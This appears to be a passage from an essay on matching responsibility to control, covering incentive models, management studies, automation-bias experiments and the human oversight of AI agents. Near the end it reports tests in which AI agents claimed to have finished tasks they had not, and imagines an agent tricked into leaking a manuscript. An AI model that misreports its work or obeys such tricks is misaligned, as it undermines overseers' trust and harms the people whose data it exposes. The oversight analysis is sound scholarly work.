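With *rσ*² at 1, the share is 0.5 when *k* is 1 and 0.2 when *k* is 0.5. When *k* is zero, the share is always zero. A driver who must catch failures too fast for human reflexes has a *k* of zero, so a stake in the result would expose her to a risk she could do nothing to reduce. Here the model gives the same answer as the consistency rule. When a person partly controls a result, the model allows her a small stake in it, which the nested sets can't express.

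### Who pays for the risk

In the model the worker is free to refuse the job, so the employer has to pay her for bearing the risk. In the last row of the table, she would turn the job down without the fixed payment of 0.06. An employer who could force her to take the job would save that payment, and she would work just as hard, because the payment doesn't affect her effort. So the improvement in her conduct can't show that the arrangement is fair.

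Ed, the building contractor, could charge more to cover the risk of finishing the dormitory late. A colonel whose general threatens to take away her command can't charge more for that risk. A volunteer who takes responsibility for dangerous roads in her neighbourhood isn't paid, but nobody fines her when a car crashes there.

In the model, luck raises the agent's pay as often as it lowers it. A navy punishes a captain whose ship collides, but it doesn't reward him for the nights when his watch was careless and no other ship happened to be near. The model could include such one-sided penalties, but the captain would then need higher pay to accept the post.

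She also has no reason to work apart from her share. Most captains want their passengers to live, whatever happens to their own careers, so they need a smaller stake to be careful. Careers also motivate people. In another paper, from 1982, Holmström considered an employee whose current pay doesn't depend on performance but whose future pay does. He found that people may work too hard early in their careers and too little when they are older.

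Most jobs also consist of several tasks. Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong incentives can draw effort towards whatever the employer can measure. The Academy gives the example of teachers who neglect creativity and independent thinking because their salaries depend on test scores. A ferry company that fines its captains for late arrivals would get punctual ferries, but some captains might sail in fog to avoid a fine.

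The general has a better argument when people work in teams. Suppose, leaving luck aside for now, that two bakers share their takings equally. A baker who does an extra pound's worth of work gets only 50p of it, so she works half as hard as would be best for both of them. Holmström showed in 1982 that an outside owner can solve this problem, because the bakers' earnings no longer have to add up to the takings. The owner could pay each baker the whole of the takings minus a fixed charge. Both would then work at the best level, but each would lose a pound for every pound's worth of work the other failed to do.

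This is an economic reason to make someone bear the consequences of what a colleague does. It also explains why shares of responsibility don't have to add up to 100 per cent. But if the takings also depend on luck, each baker bears all of that risk rather than half, and the owner has to pay both of them for bearing it.

### Wider accountability in companies

Robert Simons, who studies management at Harvard Business School, thinks many companies break the controllability principle on purpose. He compares a manager's *span of control*, the resources she commands, with her *span of accountability*, the measures by which her superiors judge her. *Accountability and Control as Catalysts for Strategic Exploration and Exploitation* (Simons, 2010), which draws on 102 field studies, reports that the two closely matched in only a few tasks and functions, mostly where the company wanted to exploit what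 it already did well. Accountability was usually wider, and Simons calls the difference the "Entrepreneurial Gap". He suggests that senior managers create it to get people to innovate and work across departments.

strategy+business' *Broader Reach, More Innovation*, a summary of the paper, puts the share of organisations with such a gap at 70 per cent. At one investment bank, senior executives had judged group heads on narrow measures of transaction volume. They then made them accountable for winning their own business, distributing resources and deciding when to cut costs. At a technology start-up, executives went the other way and gave managers narrow roles with strict standards, because they wanted to reduce costs.

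The bank is a poor example of responsibility exceeding control, because the group heads seem to have gained authority to make decisions along with their targets. The Academy reports a related idea from Oliver Hart's work on incomplete contracts, that giving someone the right to decide can be an alternative to paying for performance.

Henkel, a German multinational, is a clearer case. Simons and Dávila (2021), in *How Top Managers Use the Entrepreneurial Gap to Drive Strategic Change*, followed the company from 2008 to 2013 and found that its senior managers deliberately mismatched accountability and control to encourage individual initiative while introducing a new strategy.

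These studies are better evidence of what companies do than of whether the practice works. A company that collapsed after giving its managers impossible targets is less likely to let researchers study it. A study of one company over five years also can't show what would have happened if accountability and control had matched.

Simons also set a limit. *Designing High-Performance Jobs* (2005), a blog post with the same title as his 2005 *Harvard Business Review* article, quotes his condition that each employee's supply of organisational resources "should equal his or her demand for them". These resources can include help from colleagues the manager doesn't command. If she can count on that help, her accountability exceeds what she controls but perhaps not what she is able to do, since Flemisch and colleagues count other people's help as part of ability. Elided Branches (2015), a practitioner's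 reading of Simons's later work, warns that if a company doesn't agree on its priorities, its managers will fight over resources and the best political players will often win.

The largest body of data is a survey of 432 managers, in which Burkert, Fischer and colleagues (2016) found that managers whose superiors judged them on less controllable measures reported more conflict between the demands of their role. This conflict led them to interpret their role more flexibly, and they then showed more initiative. Goizueta Business School's *Managers’ performance measures and their work behavior* adds that these managers also felt more stress, and that some coped by working with their peers on problems they couldn't solve alone.

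A survey can't establish which came first, and companies may give broad, uncontrollable targets to people who already show initiative. The managers also described their own behaviour. Still, the pattern is close to what Simons would expect, and the drawback, stress, appears in the same data.

### Experiments with automated aids

Experiments can separate cause from selection, and psychologists have run several in which people work with an automated aid. They study *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on an aid's cues instead of looking for oneself. In *Automation*, Skitka measured how large this bias can be. She had 80 students fly eight simulated flights, tracking a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. She warned this half that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right.

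The aid failed to mention six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. Students with the aid still got more events right overall, 88.67 against 83.68, because the aid was usually correct.

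In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability would help with this kind of task. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through flight scenarios that gave them chances to miss events or follow bad advice. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did make fewer errors, but the researchers noticed this only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

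In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss had 52 students look for enemies in a simulated battle with help from an aid that was either 60 or 80 per cent reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

These results suggest that accountability can reduce automation bias. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), who reviewed research on the bias with health care in mind, also list an emphasis on users' accountability among the things that might reduce it. But Skitka's students could have caught every event by watching the gauges, and those who had no aid caught nearly all of them. So these experiments test whether accountability gets people to use the control they have. The general needs it to improve conduct where people lack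 control, which none of them measured.

There is also little evidence on how long the effect lasts. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published studies of accountability with automation, one by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick and one by Shah and Bliss. Most experiments on accountability are short, and in the earlier ones an experimenter was in the room as an authority figure. A captain commands for a year or more and may go months without being asked about his decisions.

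Wilkins tried to remove the authority figure. Forty people played a computer game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly on three of eleven measures: resources shared, the player's score and the partner's score. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* describes what is probably the same experiment, and adds that the accountable group took longer. People who think nobody is recording a game may not bother with it, so the comparison may exaggerate the effect of expecting an interview.

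Accountability may also reduce the errors that the experimenters counted while causing new ones that they did not. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes over-reliance, accepting an AI system's wrong advice, from under-reliance, rejecting its right advice. An overseer who will be penalized for every error she lets through might reject good advice to be safe. In Skitka's task, that would have lost the improvement from 83.68 to 88.67.

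Accountability may also work better on some kinds of over-reliance than on others. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes users who follow the machine without checking readily available contrary evidence from users who know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway. The prospect of an interview gives the careless user a reason to check. It might not change what the deferential user does, since he may think "the system told me to" is a good answer.

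### Explaining decisions or answering for results

Psychologists distinguish *process accountability*, in which a person must explain how she reached a decision, from *outcome accountability*, in which others judge her by the result. A doctor with process accountability explains why she ordered a scan. With outcome accountability alone, she gets credit if the patient recovers and criticism if he doesn't, although a good decision can turn out badly. Process accountability fits the consistency rule better because the doctor controls how she decides.

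In a 1999 review, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability improves thinking only under particular conditions. Wilkins reports that the benefits were usually greatest when people learned, before making a decision, that they would have to answer for it to an audience whose views they didn't know. Lerner and Tetlock also thought it better if the audience cared about the process rather than a particular outcome. The colonel would meet the first condition because she signs in advance, but she can guess that the people investigating soldiers' deaths will care about the outcome.

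Accountability can lead to worse decisions when people know what their audience thinks. In an experiment by Tetlock, some people shifted their opinions when they expected to justify them to someone who disagreed. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, accept that greater accountability often leads people to try harder and decide better, but warn that guessing what a third party wants can lead to worse decisions. A manager who expects the auditors to trust an algorithm may follow it against her own judgement.

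Explaining one's process isn't always useful either. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) expected it to hinder judgements that depend on remembering earlier cases and to help with those that depend on weighing information. They reported finding neither effect in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*.

### Stress, concealment and refusal

People held accountable for a result they barely control can respond by avoiding situations in which it might go wrong. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass operations, adjusted for how sick the patients were. The economist David Dranove and colleagues found in *Is More Information Better?* (2003) that hospitals and surgeons then chose healthier patients, and that sicker ones ended up worse off. The adjustments were meant to remove luck from the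 judgement, as the informativeness principle recommends, but the surgeons evidently didn't rely on them.

Concealment is harder to measure because successful concealment goes unnoticed. The Academy notes that an employer can't easily base pay on profits if the manager is able to divert them. Safety records have a similar weakness when the person who writes them will suffer for a bad one. A captain who will lose his command over any collision has a reason to keep quiet about a near miss, and if he does, other captains can't learn from it. American aviation partly addresses this problem by usually sparing pilots a penalty if they promptly report an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA, because regulators think the information is more valuable than the fine.

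In the model, people can also refuse the post, and do so whenever the pay doesn't cover the risk. Those who dislike risk most refuse first. Those who remain may be brave or may underestimate the danger. If the army can find only officers who don't believe the weapon could fire on surrendering soldiers, the form will have put the wrong people in charge of it.

Much of this depends on people agreeing about who controls what, and they often disagree. In four experiments, reported in *Superior-Subordinate Divergence in Controllability Judgments*, Gay, Jackson and colleagues found that superiors and subordinates can judge the same outcome differently even when the actual degree of control is the same. A company could reduce these disagreements by settling beforehand which kinds of bad luck it will disregard, as the owner of the kiosk might do with the weather. The manager would then know in May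 that she would lose her bonus for opening late but not because of a wet July.

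## Whether the consistency rule is a moral requirement or a design heuristic

The consistency rule could be a moral requirement or a design heuristic, a rule of thumb that usually leads to good systems. A kiosk owner who promises in May to disregard a wet July when she sets the manager's bonus may think it unfair to cut the bonus because of the weather, or she may only have noticed that managers who worry about the weather do worse work. If the rule is a moral requirement, a designer who breaks it wrongs somebody, however well the system works. If it is a heuristic, she may break it whenever doing so works better.

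### What the engineers claim for the rule

Flemisch and colleagues justify the two halves of the rule differently. They write that responsibility without enough authority and ability "would not be fair", but that giving authority to someone without the ability "would not be wise". An unfair arrangement gives a particular person grounds for complaint, but an arrangement can be unwise simply because it is likely to go badly.

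Elsewhere they seem to treat the rule more as a heuristic. They call consistency a "design paradigm" and "highly desirable", and warn that tensions may build up and lead to bad results if designers violate it.

They also broke the rule, as the law required, by letting the driver override the HAVEit car in an emergency that she is too slow to judge. This puts no unfair duty on her, so it isn't evidence that designers may assign people duties they can't fulfil. But it can endanger others. If she panics and steers out of the manoeuvre into a cyclist, the cyclist has a complaint about her permission to override, which was described merely as "not wise".

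Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) make a stronger claim in *Meaningful human control*. The phrase comes from debates about autonomous weapons and means that people should remain in control of systems that use AI, and so be morally responsible for what the systems do. They propose four properties that such a system should have. One, based on Flemisch and colleagues' rule, is that a person's responsibility should be commensurate with her ability and authority to control the system. They want to keep people from being made scapegoats when something goes wrong. Giving someone the final say isn't enough, because a manager who signs off a program's hiring recommendations without assessing the candidates has authority but is in no position to use it well.

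They think that a system completely lacking any of the four properties is not under meaningful human control, and that AI can't be ethical without such control. On their view, commensurate responsibility is therefore a necessary condition of ethical AI and not just a heuristic, though they add that every property comes in degrees and that having all four may not be enough. But their argument concerns whether anyone can properly be responsible for what the system does, and it doesn't settle whether a person with too much responsibility has been wronged.

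### The double bind

Woods, Cook and Dekker tied responsibility to authority before Flemisch and colleagues did, but they were mainly interested in accidents. In *Operating at the Sharp End*, Cook and Woods (1994) define a responsibility-authority double bind as being responsible for an outcome but lacking the authority to take the actions one thinks necessary. The "sharp end" is where people deal directly with a dangerous process, as anaesthetists and pilots do.

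*Behind Human Error* describes a nuclear power plant that Hirschhorn studied. After the Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission encouraged utilities to write detailed work procedures, and the plant's managers ordered staff to follow them word for word. But the procedures were incomplete, sometimes contradictory, and did not cover every situation that arose. Employees could be at fault whether they followed a bad procedure or departed from it, and always waiting for permission would hold up the work. Operators held licences and could face personal fines for errors. Hirschhorn wrote that they and their supervisors felt accountable for things they could "neither influence nor control".

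They coped by developing a "covert work system", which one of them described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said". The official way of changing the procedures was slow and cumbersome. The secrecy was probably a danger in itself. Managers who believed that everyone was complying had little reason to correct the procedures, and a new employee might have followed them.

Software can create the same bind. *Behind Human Error* considers an *expert system*, a program that diagnoses faults by asking an operator questions. The operator is responsible for the diagnosis, but she mainly supplies data while the program controls how the problem gets solved. She will be wrong if she rejects a correct answer, accepts an incorrect one, or rightly distrusts the program but can't solve the problem herself. Calling the program's answer "advice" doesn't help her much, since people will judge her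 choice after they know how it turned out.

According to Cook and Woods, the evidence that splitting authority from responsibility makes it harder to handle surprises is limited but consistent. They cite Hirschhorn's study and a 1987 study of expert systems. This evidence seems to conflict with the finding that managers showed more initiative when their superiors judged them on things they didn't control. But the workers at the nuclear plant showed initiative too, and had to hide it because their managers had forbidden it. Companies that want enterprising managers usually leave them some freedom to improvise. The plant's trouble probably came from forbidding people to do what their jobs demanded.

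This safety argument supports the rule only as a heuristic. If the plant's procedures had been complete and correct, word-for-word compliance might have worked well. But a technician fined by the regulator for following a faulty procedure would have a complaint even if the plant had the best safety record in the country.

### When a machine should take over

One way out of a double bind is to give people back their authority. Charles Billings, who wrote about aircraft automation, held that people must keep effective authority if they are to remain responsible for safe operation. Others have said that a human must always have final authority over automation. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that giving humans final authority is sometimes a mistake.

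Suppose the car in front brakes hard and the driver behind doesn't react. Her car's computer has to recognise the danger, which it does with probability *d*, and notice that she isn't braking, which it does with probability *n*. It can then either warn her or brake by itself. Let *r* be the probability that she responds to a warning in time. If the computer's two kinds of error are independent, the chances of preventing an accident are

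*P*(warning) = *d* · *n* · *r*

*P*(automatic braking) = *d* · *n*

Since *r* can't be more than 1, automatic braking prevents at least as many of these accidents as the warning does, and it prevents more whenever some drivers ignore the warning or respond too late. If *d* is 0.95, *n* is 0.98 and *r* is 0.7, the warning works 65 per cent of the time and automatic braking 93 per cent.

Inagaki and Sheridan point out that the computer can also detect a danger where none exists. A needless warning is annoying, but a needless emergency stop may cause the car behind to hit the driver's car. We therefore can't tell from the two formulas alone which system is safer, because that depends on how often each kind of situation occurs. Suppose a fleet of cars meets 1,000 emergencies in which the driver doesn't brake, and a million harmless moments when the driver isn't braking and the computer might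 wrongly detect a danger. Suppose also that one needless stop in ten causes a crash and that needless warnings cause none.

| | False detection in 1 harmless moment per 1,000 | False detection in 5 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents prevented by braking but not by warnings | 279 | 279 |
| Needless emergency stops | 980 | 4,900 |
| Crashes caused by needless stops | 98 | 490 |
| Automatic braking compared with warnings | 181 fewer crashes | 211 more crashes |

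So if the computer is good enough, it should take over. Inagaki and Sheridan reach the same conclusion about a driver who starts to change lanes when a faster car is coming up behind. The computer could warn her, stiffen the steering wheel so that she has to push harder (*soft protection*), or briefly ignore her steering (*hard protection*). Hard protection prevents the most accidents, but it also stops her when she is right and the computer is wrong. In simulator experiments with a computer that made no errors, drivers accepted automatic braking but were more reluctant about hard protection. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people may let a machine do something they failed to do, but object when it stops them from acting as they want.

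They say less about responsibility. They write that if a person had far too little time to act, it "may not be wise" to blame her just because she had all the authority, but they leave open who should answer instead. Billings's premise suggests a possible answer because it is conditional. People must keep authority only if they are to remain responsible, so a car may take over the braking if responsibility for braking passes to the people who made the car.

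The kind of protection affects what a driver is responsible for. Suppose she feels the wheel stiffen, pushes through the resistance and hits a motorcyclist. She had the authority to decide, and the wheel had given her a reason to look again, so others can fairly ask her why she went ahead. Now suppose she tries to swerve round a ladder in the road, but the computer mistakenly ignores her steering and she hits the ladder. Nobody should hold her responsible for failing to swerve.

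### Blame, tasks, costs and explanations

Someone whose responsibility exceeds their control might face blame, a task, a cost or a demand for an explanation. The consistency rule may be a moral requirement for some of these and a heuristic for others. One can test this by asking whether a breach would wrong somebody even if the system performed better than any alternative, and whether a good enough reason, pay or the person's consent would remove the objection. If a breach wrongs nobody, the rule is only a heuristic. If it wrongs somebody and nothing removes the objection, the rule is a strict requirement. It could also be a claim that a person can give up, as a householder can let the neighbours walk across her lawn.

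Suppose a factory has fewer accidents when its managers blame whoever was standing nearest to the machine. The worker they blame can object that she did nothing wrong, and that a better safety record doesn't change this. Even if blame is just a tool justified by its effects, like a speed camera, it would probably stop working here if everyone in the factory knew that the blamed workers were innocent, so the managers would have to mislead people. Sepinwall could defend some blame without fault, but her defence relies on a relationship with a wrongdoer, which the worker doesn't have just because she stood near a machine.

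Paying an innocent worker doesn't justify blaming her either, since to compensate her for the blame is to admit that she had a complaint. Kiener's objection to the blank check applies to consent. A press officer may agree to face the public's anger over her company's mistake, and that may be a reasonable job, but it doesn't make her blameworthy. Of the four parts of the rule, the limit on blame comes nearest to a strict requirement, although the control it requires may be earlier control, or only guidance control.

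Suppose a car company tells drivers that they must catch every steering failure, including those too fast for human reflexes, and crashes fall because drivers now watch the road. Even if nobody punishes a driver for missing such a failure, the company may still wrong her, because if she believes it, she may think for the rest of her life that she should have saved her passenger. If simply telling drivers to watch the road would work as well, the company has no reason to assign the impossible duty, and if it wouldn't, the company is relying on a falsehood about what drivers can do.

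Consent removes the objection if the person can grow into the task, as a trainee can with teaching and the option to leave. Sometimes a good reason is enough without consent. If a ship's officers are all dead, the survivors may put the cook in charge of a lifeboat, as long as they don't expect him to navigate like an officer. But if the task will always be impossible for him, his consent or pay would only lead other people to rely on something that won't happen, which gives them a complaint too.

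For costs, the consistency rule is only a heuristic, since it is often sensible to put a cost on someone who can reduce it. An explosives firm that pays for accidents it could not have prevented isn't wronged, because it keeps the profits and can send fewer lorries. An uninsured nurse who has to drive to work might well be wronged if she had to pay for such an accident, but mainly because of how much she could lose and how little choice she has. Her lack of control over the accident can't fully explain the wrong, because most people think it fair to pay taxes to repair flood damage that no taxpayer caused. Insurance, pay or a good public purpose can remove the objection to making someone bear a cost they couldn't prevent.

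The child's parents don't wrong the lorry driver by asking him to explain, and they don't need his consent to ask. The limits on their right to ask, and on what a prosecutor may do with his answer, concern how people demand the explanation.

Someone responsible for explaining a decision needs to be able to explain it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe software that scores job applicants' video interviews by facial expression, word choice and tone of voice. The employer sets a passing score and receives a list of those who passed, but no explanation of the scores. If the employer orders a recruiter to tell rejected applicants why they failed, she can't, and paying her more wouldn't help the applicants. The employer should get the reasons from the supplier or let applicants question somebody who knows them.

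Flemisch and colleagues' word "fair" therefore suits the limits on blame and on impossible tasks. For costs, "wise" would have been the better word.

### Satisfying the rule with nobody responsible

The rule sets upper limits on responsibility but no lower limit, so a designer can satisfy it by removing responsibility. If nobody may change anything and nobody is responsible for anything, the sets *A* and *R* are empty and *R* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *B* holds for everyone. The managers of the nuclear plant could have ended the double bind by promising that nobody who followed the procedures would be held responsible for the result. An employee watching a pump overheat would then have had less reason to speak up.

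Dan Davies calls such arrangements "accountability sinks" in his book *The Unaccountability Machine*. *Accountability Sinks*, an essay on the idea, gives the example of a couple who quarrel about the washing-up and agree to do it in alternate weeks. This gives neither of them too much responsibility, but when one falls ill the dishes pile up, because the other doesn't feel responsible when it isn't his turn.

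The hiring software could produce a more serious case. Suppose the supplier doesn't follow up the applicants whom the software rejects.

| Task | Employer responsible? | Supplier responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the passing score | Yes | No |
| Make the software score interviews as the contract describes | No | Yes |
| Find out whether suitable applicants are failing | No, because it sees only those who pass | No, because it never hears how the others do elsewhere |

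Neither company's responsibility exceeds what it can do, but nobody is responsible for the third task. The common division of responsibility between a machine's developers and its operator can leave a similar gap, since the machine may still hurt someone even if both do their part.

The management writer Peter Drucker supplied the missing half when he wrote, in a sentence the Drucker Institute quotes, that authority without responsibility is tyranny and responsibility without authority is impotence. If the employer decides whom to interview, Drucker would make it responsible for those decisions. But this principle doesn't help when a designer has removed the authority as well, because it doesn't cover tasks that no one has permission to do.

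Designers therefore need a further condition on total coverage. Let *T* be the set of tasks that somebody has to do if the system is to treat people safely and properly, and let *R*₁ to *R*ₙ be the responsibilities of the *n* people involved. The condition is

*T* ⊆ *R*₁ ∪ *R*₂ ∪ … ∪ *R*ₙ

Every task in *T* must be somebody's responsibility, so under the consistency rule somebody must be able and allowed to do it. If nobody is, the designer has to give someone the means, or not run the system in those conditions. The second option fits a property described by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, that designers should define the situations in which a system ought to operate, as well as those in which it can.

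The condition doesn't guarantee that people can do all their tasks at once, so designers still need to check for conflicts like the lifeguard's with two drowning swimmers. No one can list every task beforehand, either. The couple's rota covered the washing-up in an ordinary week but not the job of noticing that the rota had broken down, so *T* should include looking for unassigned tasks. Some tasks also need several people, as with the polluted lake, and someone has to coordinate them.

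Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want people to be able, after an accident, to trace any consequence of the system's actions back to the human decisions that led to it. They also adopt a condition from earlier work that at least one person who designs or uses the system must have a proper moral and technical understanding of it. But that person may lack the authority to stop the system.

Coverage can require that somebody pay and explain, but it shouldn't require that somebody always be to blame. Some accidents happen even though everyone did everything they should have, and a company that insisted on finding a culprit would go back to blaming whoever was nearest.

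If nobody can answer a rejected applicant, the applicant has a complaint even if the software picks better employees than any recruiter would. This is a reason to think that coverage, like the consistency rule, is more than a heuristic. The consistency rule protects the people who work in a system, whereas coverage protects the people the system affects.

### Whom the rule binds

Flemisch and colleagues say that the people who develop a system beforehand and evaluate it afterwards determine most of what matters for consistency. They call these people and their equipment the *meta-system*. This suggests that the rule is mainly an instruction to those who assign posts, and doesn't directly limit what a post-holder owes others.

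The two readings have different implications when someone breaks the rule. Suppose a hospital leaves one nurse in charge of thirty patients on a night when she can safely look after ten. If the rule binds the hospital, the hospital has wronged her, but she still has to help the patients she can reach, call for more staff and tell her managers. If a patient dies while she is saving another, the family should blame the hospital. If the rule instead limited her duties directly, she could say that twenty of the patients were not her concern, which can't be right, because nobody else is there. Applying the rule to whoever assigns the duties also fits the enslaved carer in Adams's example, who owes care to a child although nobody had any right to assign it to her.

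People who hold posts can also do wrong. An envoy who accepts a peace mission he knows he can't carry out misleads the people who rely on him, whatever his government did. The rule against taking or keeping a post on false pretences is therefore a rule about honesty. The resident who takes responsibility for the roads in her neighbourhood assigns it to herself, so she can't complain of unfair treatment. Her neighbours can still complain if she falsely says she has a plan.

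A hospital manager may answer that she had no money for a second nurse. If so, her responsibility for staffing the ward exceeded her ability to do it, and whoever set her budget broke the rule toward her. The engineers who left the override in the HAVEit car were in a similar position, since only lawmakers could have let them remove it. Such excuses can be followed upward until they reach someone who could have decided otherwise. In the hospital, that person must be able either to pay for another nurse or to close the ward to new patients. If nobody can do either, the hospital has failed the test of coverage, even if every excuse was true.

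## What follows for people who oversee AI systems

A firm that can't supervise an AI system can switch it off, just as a hospital that can't find enough nurses can close a ward to new patients. But the firm will often prefer to appoint an overseer, who monitors the system and can intervene or set its limits. Lawmakers like this arrangement partly because they hope people will catch dangerous mistakes, and partly because they want somebody to be responsible when something goes wrong. An overseer without real control may be unable to catch those mistakes, and it may be wrong to hold them responsible.

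Researchers disagree about how much control an overseer needs to be responsible. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that she is responsible only for what she has the power, knowledge and self-control to affect. Baum and colleagues think that someone who sets an AI agent's limits beforehand must answer for harm that she could neither foresee nor stop. Kevin Baum and Markus Langer worked on both papers, and the two accounts are more compatible than they first seem.

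### The person who watches

Sterz and colleagues assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. An overseer is effective, in their view, if and only if she meets four conditions:

- *Causal power.* She can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access.* She knows enough about her situation to recognise the risk and what would reduce it.
- *Self-control.* She can decide on any course of action open to her, and carry it out.
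- *Fitting intentions.* She wants to do the job properly.

A person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk. An effective overseer is a responsible one who also has fitting intentions. A racist who supervises university admissions software and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly is therefore responsible for what he does but isn't an effective overseer.

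These conditions are close to the engineers' requirements of ability and authority, but they exclude authority that exists only on paper. Sterz and colleagues call a broken stop button a pseudo-option, and use the same term for an objection that everyone ignores by default. A real option can also be useless if the overseer has only a split second to use it, or if the work, such as supervising a fleet of automated vehicles, is too dull for any normal person to keep paying attention. A company therefore can't consistently say both that its overseer had no real chance to prevent an accident and that she was responsible for failing to prevent it.

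Suppose someone has disconnected the stop button without the overseer's knowledge, and she is watching a film when the machine injures a worker. She had no power to stop the machine, so she isn't responsible for the injury. She is still to blame for watching the film, just as Jones in Fischer's example is to blame for not trying to save a child, although sharks would have stopped him.

Sterz and colleagues say that severe lack of sleep can remove an overseer's self-control. She may be derivatively responsible for what she then misses if she stayed up all night at a party, but not if her employer gave her three night shifts in a row.

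### The person who sets the limits

An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps without asking permission for each one. Baum and colleagues imagine the leader of a research group who lets an agent handle her correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts replies and declines meetings, dozens of times an hour. Approving every action would take up the time she hoped to save, but if she only looks at overall patterns, she may notice a harmful one too late. For example, the agent might decline many meetings in a week, each for a good reason, before she sees that most were with students who needed her help.

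Baum and colleagues want her to write a *normative agenda* before the agent starts. It states what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which considerations matter (such as confidentiality and her duty to students), and when it must hand a decision back to her. She then reads the records of what it did and revises the agenda. They argue from three premises that she is thereby fulfilling a moral duty:

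1. Prospective responsibility is a duty, attached to a role, to guard against the harms that one's activities impose on others.
2. The agenda spells out what a person's roles require of her, so this kind of oversight is also grounded in her roles.
3. When the activity is deploying an agent, guarding against the harms consists in writing and maintaining the agenda.

On this view, overseeing the agent in this way fulfills her duty, and her role requires nothing more, but she must actually inspect the records and act on what she finds. The provider, the company that supplied the agent, has its own duties.

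Even so, the claim that nothing more is required seems too strong. If the agent sends a student's medical letter to a journalist, the group leader should call the journalist and warn the student, though neither step changes the agent's limits. So either the agenda must include what she will do after such a failure, or her duty is wider than the agenda.

If harm occurs although she did everything well, she is strictly answerable, like the lorry driver, because she had an earlier chance to take precautions. Baum and colleagues use Duff's principle that a person's prospective duties limit what she can later be questioned about, so others should ask whether her agenda was adequate to her role, not whether she could have stopped a particular email. A student whom the agent turned away is entitled to an answer even if nobody can work out why the agent ranked her request so low.

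The provider has to answer if the agenda was sound but the agent couldn't take it up or didn't follow it. If the group leader wrote a careless agenda or never read the records, she may be to blame. She and the provider can each be fully answerable for the same harm, since an explanation from one doesn't reduce what the other owes. Baum and colleagues think the remaining problem is to decide who should answer first.

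### Systems that nobody can oversee

Baum and colleagues hold that the same role duty requires people not to deploy a system yet if it can't be made overseeable. An overseeable agent must be able to work with limits expressed as reasons with exceptions. It must leave records that a person can realistically check against those limits, and it must adopt revisions reliably and in time for the next check. They think the evidence suggests that agents now in use don't meet these standards, and they cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished. They say people should wait to deploy high-risk agents.

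The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave similar advice in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK AI Minister* (2026), he told companies not to release a system if they can't adequately control its risks.

This rule makes strict answerability fairer. By the time the agent sends a harmful email, the group leader may have no way to stop it, but she could have chosen not to use an agent she couldn't oversee. The rule fits the coverage condition, which can likewise require a designer not to run a system.

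Baum and colleagues accept that luck still matters on their account. Suppose two group leaders write identical agendas and check the records equally well, but someone tricks one leader's agent into revealing an unpublished manuscript and nobody tries the trick on the other's. A leader now depends less on whether her agent happens to choose well each time, and more on whether her agenda happens to cover the situations that arise. Others might then treat bad luck as a fault, and say that an agenda that didn't anticipate the trick must have been inadequate. Baum and colleagues reply that she has to answer whether or not she was at fault, and that her answer can show which is true. If she could not reasonably have foreseen the trick, she has an excuse.

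That reply depends on the listeners being fair, and after a leak the missing rule will look obvious. A dated agenda and a record of her checks would help by showing what she knew at the time.

But such documents can also create an illusion of control. A firm could keep a detailed agenda, an inspection timetable and a file of signed reviews without anyone reading the records. Baum and colleagues call this "oversight theatre" and admit that their account doesn't prevent it. They say the account makes the pretence easier to identify, because a real agenda includes reasons, a real inspection looks for patterns across many actions, and the person in charge has to answer questions even if the paperwork is complete. This helps only if somebody outside the firm asks. They acknowledge that the people affected need recognised standing and resources to ask, and that the person in charge needs enough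 time. If her employer dictated some of the limits, the employer should have to explain them.

The two accounts disagree less than they seem to because they concern different kinds of responsibility. Suppose the manuscript leaks overnight through a trick nobody had thought of. The group leader was asleep and didn't know how to prevent it, so on Sterz and colleagues' conditions she wasn't responsible for preventing it. Baum and colleagues agree that nobody should blame her, but they think she owes the manuscript's author an explanation. Without this strict answerability, the author might have nobody to ask.

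### Feeling responsible without control

Overseers' own sense of when they are responsible may also not match what they could control. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone. Each watched ten 40-second videos in which the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and handed over the decision. The participant then had up to seven seconds to pick one of six possible actions or reject them all.

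A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving participants six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. A safe action was always available in the first nine rounds, but every action in the tenth led to a crash so that everyone experienced at least one. Participants then rated their own responsibility, the AI system's and its developer's on a seven-point scale.

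| Measure | One selectable action | Two, four or six selectable actions |
|---|---|---|
| Own moral responsibility | Lower than in every other group | No significant differences between the groups |
| Successful decisions in the first nine rounds | More than in every other group | No significant differences between the groups |
| Time taken to decide | Shorter than in every other group | No significant differences between the groups |
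| Developer's responsibility | No significant difference | No significant differences between the groups |

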